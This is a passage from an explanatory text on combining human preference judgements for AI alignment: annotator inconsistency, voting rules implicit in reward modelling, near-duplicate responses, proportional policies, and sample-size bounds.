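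| Kind of response | What the annotator is doing | Suggested treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | Answering only because the task requires it | Exclude it or reduce its weight |
| Constructed preference | Forming a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | Misreading the response or the task | Fix the task or screen annotators |
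| Genuine preference | Reporting a real attitude, which may still be unsettled | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these in PRISM and found 44 cases in which a participant gave identical responses from the same model to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive.

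These cases can't show how common each kind is, because the researchers selected them for their inconsistency. The classification also rests on judgement. The researchers classified a contradictory score for a greeting as a non-attitude largely because they could not think of a preference anyone might have about one. Some contradictory scores may instead come from comparison, since PRISM's participants often saw several replies side by side and might reasonably score a plain greeting lower next to a better one. The overall rate of inconsistency is also unclear. The paper reports conflicting scores in 20% of near-identical pairs in its main count, but in 55% of a much larger pool in an appendix.

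The researchers tested whether wording affects ratings in *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people in the United States rate how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. They identified three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 cases, an annotator's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator rated one of the reactor prompts 100 and the other 0.

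This is better evidence of constructed preferences, but it comes from only three pairs of prompts, and a single researcher decided that the prompts in each pair were equivalent. Annotators rated one reactor prompt 15 points more harmful on average than the other. The higher-rated prompt asked for a rapid increase in reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other asked for maximum power output, so some annotators may have seen a real difference in intent.

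### What filtering removes

If some answers are not preferences, a developer might discard the annotators who give them. Ghafouri and colleagues examined this by measuring how consistently each person rated harm. They treated a person as more consistent if their ratings varied less within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, than across random selections of their ratings. They report that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's judgement of harm on 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points.

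The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The flips come from simulated panels of five. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The headline figure of 18.6% may combine the two counts, because 17 is 18.6% of about 91 prompts and the total of 28 is 18.6% of about 150.

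This measure of consistency is also open to doubt. Suppose two people rate five prompts about drugs, ranging from a question about safe doses to a request for a recipe. The first rates them all 90, and the second gives ratings from 10 to 95. If their ratings on other subjects vary equally, the first person counts as more consistent, even though the second may have given different ratings because the prompts asked for different things.

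Filtering also changes who is represented. Less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful (the correlation was −0.65), so removing them reduces the influence of permissive people. For example, 100 annotators might answer the medical question, 60 for the full answer and 40 for a referral. If the developer asks again and drops everyone who contradicts themselves, that might remove 24 of the 60 and four of the 40, leaving a tie with 36 on each side.

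The right count depends on how the 28 people chose their answers. If they had chosen at random, their first answers should have split about evenly, but 24 of them chose the full answer. Either a weak preference or a shared habit, such as clicking on the longer reply, pushed them in one direction, and the consistency test can't distinguish the two. Ghafouri and colleagues treat inconsistent annotators' tendency to choose permissive answers as a sign of bias, but it could equally be evidence that these annotators have preferences, though weaker ones.

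In the paper's data, demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so filtering would probably not remove any one demographic group. But the loss is hard to repair with quotas or weights, because these rely on recorded traits and the excluded people differ from the others mainly in their opinions.

The alternative is to keep everyone and use repeated answers to measure the strength of their preferences. Someone who picks A three times out of four would count as three quarters for A and one quarter for B. Ghafouri and colleagues think that training on such weak preferences can be defensible, though they would still exclude non-attitudes. People who answer at random do limited harm to a majority vote. Adding 100 of them to a group split 60–40 gives 110–90 on average, so the same side wins, although a small sample is more likely to get the result wrong. Ghafouri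 and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that filtering or weighting by consistency improves a reward model. Until then, counting inconsistent people fractionally seems safer than removing them.

### Checks to build in

Repeating items is the cheapest way to check annotators' consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in a different session. On a job of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. But judging an individual's consistency takes at least 15 to 20 repeats, or roughly 190 to 400 items per person at those rates. PRISM and Community Alignment both averaged far fewer items per person. A developer that wants a representative sample should spread its questions over many people, but it can then estimate how consistent the whole pool is without being able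 to tell which members are unreliable.

Reworded items test whether an answer depends on the phrasing. The paper recommends preparing alternative versions of 10–15% of items and showing them to different annotators, or to the same annotator some days apart. The new wording must not change the question. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" are different questions, so different answers to them would not show that phrasing matters. These checks also miss consistent differences in how annotators interpret a word. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will pass. Detecting this requires interviews or a comparison of how different groups use the scale.

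Randomising the order of responses protects against annotators who favour a position on the screen. Suppose 20% of annotators always pick the response on the left, and the rest prefer response A to response B by 60 to 40. A gets 68% of the votes if it is always on the left, but loses with 48% if it is always on the right. Random placement gives A 58% on average, because the votes based on position split evenly between the two responses. Showing some annotators the same pair in both orders also reveals how many choose by position.

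If annotators can answer "no preference", the developer should record how often they do, since heavy use can point to an unclear question, and should not penalise them for it. The developer also has to decide how to count these answers, because everyone in Qiu's model ranks the outcomes without ties. Counting such an answer as half a vote for each side has the same effect on the choice of profile as leaving it out, but replacing it with an answer from someone who has a preference can change the choice. If only one person in five cares about the crude joke, replacement gives that fifth of the population the joke's entire weight of 0.2, and they could change the choice of profile on politics as well.

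## Choosing the rule that combines the answers

When every issue has two outcomes, the simplest rule is to count agreements. Qiu's paper, written at CHAI, defines the majority vote mechanism this way:

chosen profile = the candidate profile that agrees with the largest share of sampled answers

Suppose a developer collects ten answers in the three-request example.

| Request | Answers for A | Answers for B | Agree with AAA | Agree with BBB | Agree with ABB |
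| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical question | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Political question | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Crude joke | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

AAA wins with six agreements, although its population utility is only 0.51 and ABB's is 0.59. It wins because both people who judged the joke wanted it, which happens 36% of the time when 60% of the population wants it. With five medical, three political and two joke answers, the mechanism picks ABB only about 45% of the time, more because the sample is tiny than because of the rule.

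The vote is between the profiles that training can produce, so ABA is not an option, although it would agree with seven answers.

The main reason to use this rule is that it directly targets population utility. Qiu proves that, given enough answers, the chosen profile is almost certainly close to the best available. The rule also respects unanimity where the candidate space allows it. If everyone wanted the full medical answer, every medical answer in the sample would favour ABB over BBB, and the other answers would favour neither. BBB could then win only if the sample contained no medical answers.

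The mechanism's weakness is that it counts every agreement equally, no matter how much the person cares. The total also doesn't show who disagrees, so the mechanism can favour a profile that gives some people nothing they want.

### Partial agreement

With three or more outcomes, an annotator's ranking can partly agree with a candidate profile, so it is no longer clear what to count. Qiu therefore uses scoring mechanisms. A scoring rule gives a number to each pair of rankings, one from the annotator and one from the candidate profile, and the mechanism picks the profile with the highest average:

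average score of C = average of s(annotator's ranking, C's ranking of the same issue)

For example, suppose the medical question has three possible replies (a full answer, a brief answer and a referral), and people rank them as follows.

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35% | Full | Brief | Referral |
| 25% | Brief | Full | Referral |
| 15% | Brief | Referral | Full |
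| 25% | Referral | Full | Brief |

One scoring rule gives a point if the combined ranking and a person's ranking have the same reply on top. Under this rule, the brief answer comes first, because 40% of people rank it first, against 35% for the full answer and 25% for the referral. Another rule's score is the share of pairs of replies that both rankings put in the same order. In head-to-head votes, the full answer beats each of the others by 60 to 40, and the brief answer beats the referral by 75 to 25. The best ranking under this rule is therefore full, brief, referral, with an average score of (0.60 + 0.60 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.65. The best ranking with the brief answer on top scores 0.58.

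Qiu proves that scoring mechanisms also come close to the best available average, given enough data and a finite number of issues. But this guarantee applies to whichever score the developer picked, so the developer can't determine from any amount of data whether favourites or head-to-head votes matter more.

### What reward modelling computes

Developers rarely choose one of these rules explicitly. They fit a reward model, and the fitting procedure combines the answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* points out that this procedure amounts to a voting rule even when the designers mean to stay neutral.

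The standard Bradley–Terry fit minimises

loss = −Σ log[1 / (1 + e^(−lead))] + (λ/2) Σ score²

where the first sum runs over all comparisons, and the lead is the winner's score minus the loser's. The second sum is a small penalty on extreme scores. Without it, a response that won every comparison would have no best score, because a higher one would always fit better.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that these scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. Elections use an equivalent version based on points. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to their second choice and none to their last.

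An equation from Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, explains why the two orders match. At the best fit, each response satisfies

actual win rate = predicted win rate + a small positive multiple of its score

Both terms on the right increase with the score, so a response with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score.

The result requires unlimited data, pairs of responses drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any response. Real projects meet none of these conditions exactly. If some responses appear in more comparisons than others, wins against them count for more. Real reward models also compute scores from shared features, which restricts the scores they can give. The Borda count therefore describes how the fitting procedure would rank responses under ideal conditions.

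With two responses, the Borda count agrees with a majority vote. With more, it also rewards a response for beating weak alternatives, which gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the population above, the full answer scores 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 points, the brief answer 0.40 + 0.75 = 1.15 and the referral 0.65. Suppose the 25% who rank brief, full, referral falsely report that they prefer the referral to the full answer. The full answer then drops to 0.95, the referral rises to 0.90, and their favourite, the brief answer, wins with 1.15.

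### Strength of preference

The Borda count also ignores how strong people's preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile in people's individual rankings. A response at the top of someone's ranking therefore counts the same whether they love it or only mildly prefer it to the others.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to university. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US federal aid for low-income students. Suppose leaving the grants out is worth one unit to each of the 80% of users with high incomes, while including them is worth 20 units to each of the other 20%. Including them gives an average net benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units, but 80% of users prefer answers without them, so the reward model learns to score those answers higher.

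More data wouldn't help, because people make the same choices whether the grants are worth 20 units to low-income students or only one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. The method of Ge, Halpern and colleagues avoids the problem only by assuming that everyone's preferences have the same overall strength. The Borda order matches the order of average utility when disagreement has the same random pattern for every response, but the Pell Grant case doesn't meet that condition because opinions about the grants vary in a lopsided way.

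Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving intense preferences more influence could let a few people with extreme views outweigh everyone else. They propose estimating a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution indicates disagreement, and a cautious developer can rank responses by the low end of their distributions.

They tried this on Anthropic's 2022 dataset, in which annotators judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful reply. A standard reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful reply higher on 25.1% of the jailbreaks. Ranking replies by the bottom 1% of the estimated distribution reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The conflict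 in this data was between two sets of instructions, so the experiment does not show that the method would protect a minority of annotators who disagree with the rest.

### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often produce several versions of the same reply, and including them can change the Borda winner. Suppose A is the full medical answer, B is a referral, and B′ is the same referral with a spelling mistake. If 60% of the population rank them A, B, B′ and 40% rank them B, B′, A, then B wins, although A would win if B′ were left out.

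- A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2
- B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4
- B′: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

B wins, although 60% of people prefer A to either referral. Without B′, A would win by 0.6 to 0.4. Every annotator ranks B above B′, its misspelt copy, and the Borda count gives B as much credit for this as for beating a serious alternative.

A duplicate can do harm even when nobody can tell it from the original. If the earlier population is offered a reworded referral alongside the full answer, the brief answer and the original referral, annotators choose between the two referrals at random.

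| Reply | Borda points with one referral | Borda points with two referrals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full answer | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| Brief answer | 1.15 | 1.90 |
| Referral | 0.65 | 1.15 each |

Although nobody's opinion has changed, the brief answer overtakes the full answer because it does better against referrals, and there are now two of them.

Procaccia and colleagues define a method as robust to approximate clones if adding a response sufficiently similar to an existing one barely changes any score, and the two responses get nearly equal scores. They prove that the standard fit fails this test. To fix this, they weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. They multiply each comparison's term in the loss by the weights of its two responses, and weight the penalty in the same way.

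They illustrate the weights with a square whose sides have length 1. Responses at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a fourth response is added very close to one of the corners weighted 0.375, the response at that corner drops to 0.025 and the new one gets 0.395. Together the two have 0.42, slightly more than the corner had alone, because the other two weights fall from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24. In the example with two referrals, the referrals would likewise share the weight of one, and the full answer would return to first place.

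The repair does not fix the spelling-mistake example. If B and B′ split a weight of 0.5 equally, the weighted win rates (counting half a win for each response against itself) are 0.575 for B and 0.55 for A, so B still wins. The proof assumes that annotators choose almost at random between very similar responses. A spelling mistake can violate this assumption because it hardly changes the meaning but makes nearly everyone choose the same way.

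Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small experiment with the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average score on the original data, but art overtook it once the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weighted fit, the averages hardly changed. The experiment shows that the problem can occur outside a contrived table of votes, but not how often, since the researchers chose the prompt and simulated the annotators to illustrate the problem.

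The theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair of responses, but in practice a response may appear in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as a single alternative. The developer would then have to decide what counts as similar. Two medical answers that differ only in the dosage have almost identical text, but one could be dangerous.

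### Keeping only the majority's label

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes. Response A in the spelling example and the full answer in the other example are both Condorcet winners. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why training from human feedback works well when its voting rule can fail to select a Condorcet winner.

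They attribute this to developers usually paying only one person to judge each comparison. In OpenAI's InstructGPT project, an annotator ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which gives six to 36 comparisons. With one judgement per pair, each response has a recorded share of either 0 or 1 against each rival, so its Borda count is its number of wins divided by the number of comparisons. A response that beats all the others in the data must therefore come first.

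This is only a partial explanation, because the winner in the data may not be the population's winner. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a randomly chosen annotator has a 40% chance of choosing B. A reward model also generalises between similar prompts, so single judgements on many similar comparisons probably affect it much like repeated judgements on one. In that case it learns something closer to the share of people who prefer each option, and the Borda count's problems return.

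When several annotators judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping only the majority's label. The loss becomes

loss = −Σ log[1 / (1 + e^(−lead of the majority's choice))]

with one term for each pair of responses, however many people judged it. They prove that this ranks responses by Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals each response beats in a majority vote. In the spelling example, A beats two rivals, B beats one and B′ beats none, so A wins. The full answer likewise beats every rival, with or without the reworded referral. If every annotator has a complete ranking, a Condorcet winner always comes first, and a response that everybody prefers to another always ranks above it. Majorities can run in a circle, however, so that no response beats all the others, and near-duplicates can then still change Copeland's winner.

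The repair requires many more judgements. With 9,000 judgements, a developer can compare 9,000 pairs once or 3,000 pairs three times. Small panels are also not very reliable. If the population is split 60 to 40, the majority label matches the larger side 65% of the time with three annotators, 68% with five and 85% with 25. A panel of three therefore uses three times as many judgements as a single annotator but matches the larger side only five percentage points more often. Panels are more useful when most people agree and mistakes are careless. If 90% of people prefer A, a panel of three chooses A 97% of the time.

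Majority labels also discard the size of the majority. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the actual shares for a single pair gives a lead of 0.04 for a 51–49 split and 4.6 for a 99–1 split. Majority labelling gives both splits the same label, so the reward model can't learn that one preference is nearly universal and the other is close to a tie. A few more answers could also reverse the 51–49 label.

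The same people may lose these votes each time. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research showing that majority voting among annotators can under-represent some social groups, and that the bias carries over into models trained on the labels. Majority labelling is easiest to defend when annotators stand in for the designers and their disagreements are mostly mistakes. It is harder to defend when annotators represent a divided public, because the votes it discards are then real preferences.

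### The worst-off group

A developer that worries about permanent losers can maximise the satisfaction of the worst-off group:

chosen profile = the candidate profile whose lowest group utility is highest

Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF (2024) applies this idea to language models. For the earlier population in the three-request example, the groups would be the 40% of people who hold ABB, the 20% who hold ABA, the 10% who hold BBA and the 30% who hold BAA.

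| Profile | Those who hold ABB | ABA | BBA | BAA | Lowest | Population utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAA | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.51 |
| BBB | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| ABB | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.59 |

The rule picks BBB, which raises the worst-off group's utility from 0 under ABB to 0.3 but lowers population utility from 0.59 to 0.49, the lowest of the three. Whether that is justified is a moral question, but in this case many people lose a lot, because the 40% who hold ABB go from getting everything they want to getting half of it.

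The rule also ignores the size of each group. The 10% who hold BBA are the only reason it rejects AAA, and they would have the same effect if they were 1% of the population. Without them, AAA would win easily, with a lowest utility of 0.5. A very small group, or one that exists only because of errors in the data, can therefore decide the outcome.

How the developer draws the groups matters just as much. Suppose it divides the same population into the 60% who want the joke and the 40% who don't. The lowest group utility is now 0.50 for AAA, 0.48 for BBB and 0.32 for ABB, so the rule picks AAA. Somebody must decide which divisions between people matter before protecting the worst-off has a clear meaning. The developer also has to record people's characteristics or infer the groups from linked answers.

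### Giving each favourite its share

The rules described so far choose one response or ranking for everyone. A language model can instead vary its answers. If 60% of people want a full medical answer and 40% want a referral, the model could give the full answer 60% of the time.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, developed a rule of this kind for people whose groups are unknown. They require it to satisfy four axioms:

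- **Monotonicity:** moving a response up in people's rankings never lowers its probability.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one response to another, the policy favours it too.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** each response's probability is at least some fraction α of the share of people who rank it first. With α = 1, every favourite gets its full share.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** a group that misreports its preferences can raise its favourite's probability only up to a limit that depends on the group's size.

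The Borda count violates both population axioms. With two responses, it assigns all the probability to whichever one has 51% support, and a tiny shift in opinion can reverse the result.

Drawing a person at random and using their favourite response would satisfy all four axioms. But we can't tell from comparisons how many people rank each response first. If half the population ranks three responses X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X, every comparison is a tie and Y is nobody's favourite. Every comparison is also a tie if the halves rank them Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y, but then Y is the favourite of half the population.

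Comparisons do set an upper limit. Anyone whose favourite is a certain response will choose it against every rival, so the share of such people can't exceed the response's worst result. Kim and colleagues call that worst result u and give each response a probability in proportion to it:

probability of response i = uᵢ / (sum of u over all responses)

| Reply | Worst head-to-head result (u) | Probability | True share of favourites |
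| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full answer | 0.60 | 48% | 35% |
| Brief answer | 0.40 | 32% | 40% |
| Referral | 0.25 | 20% | 25% |

Here the values of u add up to 1.25, so every favourite is guaranteed at least 1/1.25 = 80% of its share. A developer can compute this guarantee from the comparisons without knowing the true shares. The guarantee tends to be weaker when many responses are competitive. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no method based on comparisons alone can guarantee more than 2/M of each share in every population. For ten responses, that limit is 20%.

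The limit on manipulation is more impressive. If a fraction w of the population favours a response, those people can't raise its probability above (w + 1)/2 by lying, and often the limit is much lower. In the earlier example, 25% of people pretended to prefer the referral to the full answer. Under the Borda count, this turned the brief answer from a loser into the outright winner. Under the proportional rule, it lowers the full answer's u to 0.35 and raises the brief answer's probability from 32% to 40%. That equals the share of people who favour the brief answer, and in this case it is the most they can achieve by lying.

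Near-duplicates are a bigger problem, because each copy gets its own probability. Adding a reworded referral that annotators can't distinguish from the original raises the two referrals' combined probability from 20% to 33%. Ten versions would have a combined probability of 71%, although only a quarter of people want a referral. The developer would need to group similar responses before using the rule.

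Proportional answers also reduce average agreement. If opinion is split 60 to 40, always giving the majority's answer satisfies people 60% of the time, while matching the split satisfies them 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. The minority gets its preferred answer more often, but the same user may get different answers to the same question. This inconsistency seems acceptable for jokes but harder to defend for medical advice.

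A proportional rule can't always choose the Condorcet winner, because it has to leave some probability for other people's favourites. Kim and colleagues let developers compromise by multiplying each u by e^(βu) before converting it to a probability. When β is 0, the rule is unchanged. At β = 10, the full answer's probability in the example rises to 91%, and it approaches 100% as β grows further.

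The researchers tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, from which they drew 100,000 comparisons at a time. They compared it with standard training from human feedback and with Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time. Standard training's choice beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time and Nash learning's did so 77% of the time, but both methods gave some people's favourite film zero probability. The proportional rule's choice beat a random film only 60% of the time, but the rule gave every favourite at least 49% of its share. When one group misreported its preferences, its favourite gained an average of 6.1 percentage points under standard training, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under the proportional rule with β at 1.

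The results for language models are weaker. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and compared their rule with direct preference optimisation, a common method that skips the reward model. In the table, "win rate" is how often people, or GPT-4.1 in their place, would prefer the trained model's answers to the original model's. "Lowest share" is the smallest fraction that any favourite received of the probability it was due.

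| Task | Proportional rule: win rate | Proportional rule: lowest share | Direct optimisation: win rate | Direct optimisation: lowest share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourite colours, simulated people | 62% | 9% | 86% | 0% |
| Level of expertise, GPT-4.1 as annotator | 76% | 14% | 77% | 13% |
| Writing style, GPT-4.1 as annotator | 84% | 50% | 85% | 38% |

The rule increased proportionality considerably in the writing-style test and lowered the win rate only slightly. It made almost no difference in the expertise test. In the colour test, the win rate fell sharply, yet the worst-represented favourite still received only 9% of its share. GPT-4.1 also classified the answers in the expertise and style tests, which adds noise to those figures. No human annotators took part in the language-model tests, so support for proportional training still comes mainly from the proofs and the film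 data.

### Matching the rule to the aim

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes choosing a voting rule as a trade-off among properties such as selecting Condorcet winners, ignoring near-duplicates and resisting strategic answers. A developer therefore has to decide which of these properties matters most for the requests in question.

| Aim | Rule | What it requires | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
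| Highest average agreement, two outcomes | Majority vote mechanism | Single answers, with issues sampled by weight | Ignores strength of preference and who loses |
| Highest average agreement, several outcomes | Scoring mechanism | Rankings and a chosen score | The result depends on the score |
| A cheap overall ranking where people mostly agree | Standard Bradley–Terry fit (Borda) | Comparisons spread evenly over pairs | Near-duplicates and misreporting can change the winner |
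| The same ranking despite uneven sets of responses | Weighted Bradley–Terry fit | A reliable measure of similarity | Fails if people consistently prefer one near-duplicate to another |
| The response that beats every rival by majority | Majority labels (Copeland) | Several judgements per pair | Costs more and discards the size of majorities |
| Avoiding responses that score very badly with some annotators | Low end of a score distribution | A model that estimates disagreement | May reject responses that most people want |
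| Protecting the worst-off group | Max-min | Group labels or linked answers | A tiny group can decide, and the result depends on how the groups are drawn |
| A share for every favourite, with limited gains from lying | Population-proportional rule | Good estimates of every head-to-head result | Lowers average agreement and rewards near-duplicates |

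## How large the sample must be

In the three-request example, the majority vote mechanism picks ABB, the best available profile, less than half the time when it has ten answers. A developer can improve on that by collecting more answers, and the number it needs depends mainly on how accurate it wants to be and how many profiles it is choosing between. The size of the population hardly matters, so a random sample large enough for a town is also large enough for the whole world, although drawing one from the whole world is much harder.

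### From one profile to many

Suppose a developer wants to know the population utility of a single profile and settles on that profile before collecting any answers. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the profile's sample utility is off by ε or more after n independent answers:

P(error of ε or more) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, which requires 738 individual-issue pairs. Pollsters often quote about 385 for the same margin. Their figure relies on an approximation for large samples, while Hoeffding's inequality holds for every sample size and every true share, so it requires a larger sample.

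Neither figure is enough if the developer chose the profile because it fitted the sample. As Qiu points out in the CHAI paper, the highest sample utility is a biased estimate of population utility, because the choice favours profiles that fit the sample by chance. Suppose everyone answers by tossing a coin, so that every profile has a population utility of 0.5, and the developer collects one answer on each of twenty requests. If training can produce only the all-A and all-B profiles, the better-fitting one matches 11.8 of the twenty answers on average, a sample utility of 0.59. If training can produce all 2^20 combinations (about a million), one of them matches all twenty answers, so its sample utility is 1 even though its population utility is still 0.5.

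The remedy is a sample so large that probably none of the candidates is far off. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. With K candidates and an acceptable failure probability δ, the developer therefore needs

K × 2e^(−2nε²) ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

At 95% confidence, this gives the following numbers of pairs.

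| Candidate profiles | Error below 0.10 | Error below 0.05 | Error below 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, fixed in advance | 185 | 738 | 18,445 |
| 3 | 240 | 958 | 23,938 |
| 8 | 289 | 1,154 | 28,842 |
| 2^20 | 878 | 3,511 | 87,760 |

The required sample grows slowly with the number of candidates but quickly with the accuracy required. Going from three candidates to a million less than quadruples the sample, while cutting the error to a fifth takes 25 times as many pairs. A better proof would not remove either dependence. Kehne (2026) notes in *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* that finding an option within ε of the best of m takes a number of samples proportional to ln(m/δ)/ε², and that no method can do better in the worst case.

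Once every candidate's sample utility is within ε of its population utility, the majority vote mechanism picks a candidate whose population utility is at most 2ε below the best available. The best candidate's sample utility is at most ε below its population utility. The winner's sample utility is at least as high as the best candidate's, and it is at most ε above the winner's own population utility.

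In the three-request example, this guarantee is weak. With 958 pairs, the winner's population utility is probably within 0.10 of ABB's 0.59, but even BBB, the worst candidate, meets that standard with 0.49. To be sure of separating ABB from AAA, which is 0.08 behind, the developer needs ε = 0.04 and 1,497 pairs. In practice, about 250 pairs would give ABB a 95% chance of winning. The bound requires six times as many partly because it treats the candidates' errors as unrelated. ABB and AAA give the same medical answer, so sampling error on the medical question affects both equally and can't change which is ahead.

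### When there are too many candidates to count

This method works only if the number of candidates is finite. A chatbot can receive infinitely many prompts, and training may be able to produce infinitely many profiles. Statistical learning theory replaces the number of candidates with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how freely the candidates can vary. In Qiu's setting, the VC dimension is the size of the largest set of issues on which the candidate space contains every possible combination of answers.

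The candidates AAA, BBB and ABB include both answers to the medical question, but they don't include all four combinations of answers to any two requests. Their VC dimension is therefore 1. If all eight profiles were candidates, it would be 3.

The VC dimension can be small even when there are infinitely many candidates. Suppose medical questions run from harmless to risky, and training can only move the point at which the model stops giving full answers and starts referring people to a doctor. Each cut-off is a different profile. But no profile gives a referral on one question and a full answer to a riskier one, so the VC dimension is again 1. On 1,000 different questions, these profiles can produce only 1,001 different sets of answers. The developer can't use the sample to distinguish between profiles that give the same answers to it, so the classical proof can count sets of answers instead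 of profiles. It then compares the sample with a second, imaginary one to cover questions that the developer never asked.

Qiu's bound for two outcomes per issue is

n ≥ (c/ε²) × d × [ln d + ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)]

where d is the VC dimension and c is a constant. With that many pairs, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the generalisation error is at most ε for every candidate profile at once. The majority vote mechanism then comes within 2ε of the best candidate, by the same argument as before. Because the guarantee covers all the candidates, it is also useful to a developer whose training procedure ends up with some other profile. The sample utility of that profile is still close to its population utility.

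### The proof

Qiu extends the classical theorem to a divided population by splitting each issue into two copies, one for each answer, and dividing the issue's weight between them in proportion to the share of the population that gives each answer. The three-request example therefore has six copies.

| Copy | Right answer | Weight | Is ABB right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical question, first copy | A | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | Yes |
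| Medical question, second copy | B | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | No |
| Political question, first copy | A | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | No |
| Political question, second copy | B | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | Yes |
| Crude joke, first copy | A | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | No |
| Crude joke, second copy | B | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | Yes |

Each copy has one right answer, as the classical theorem requires, so the theorem applies to the copies. For its conclusion to hold for the original issues too, three quantities must be the same in both versions, and this still needs to be checked.

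- **Population utility.** ABB is right on copies with a total weight of 0.30 + 0.21 + 0.08 = 0.59, which is its population utility in the original problem. The same sum works for any profile.
- **Sample utility.** If a sampled person wants A on the medical question, their answer becomes an answer about the first medical copy. A profile agrees with the new answer exactly when it agreed with the old one.
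- **VC dimension.** A profile has to give the same answer to both copies of an issue. A set that contains both copies can therefore never show every combination of answers, so the largest set that does contains at most one copy of each issue. It is no larger than before.

The theorem about copies therefore also applies to a divided population, and disagreement doesn't increase the number of pairs in the bound. A 51–49 split on an issue makes it harder to tell which answer is more popular, but a profile that gives the less popular answer loses only two percentage points of agreement on that issue.

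### What the bound can't tell a developer

Qiu's paper doesn't specify c, so the formula shows how the required sample grows but not how large it must be. With c = 1, an illustrative guess, twenty unrestricted issues would take about 72,000 pairs at ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, whereas counting the 2^20 profiles gave 3,511. A developer with a short list of candidates should therefore calculate the sample size from the number of candidates.

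For large neural networks, the VC bound is too large to be useful. A network's VC dimension generally increases with its number of adjustable parameters, and language models have billions. If the VC dimension were one billion and c were 1, the bound would exceed ten trillion pairs. Developers work with a few hundred thousand comparisons, and the resulting reward models still predict new choices much better than chance. The bound allows for every behaviour the network could represent, but training strongly favours some behaviours over others. For the same reason, the example's three-profile candidate space is a simplification, since nobody can list the profiles that a real training run might produce.

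The bound for one profile is still useful for testing a finished model, because the model no longer changes. A developer can test the model on fresh answers, and 738 independent pairs are enough to estimate its population utility to within 0.05.

### More than two outcomes

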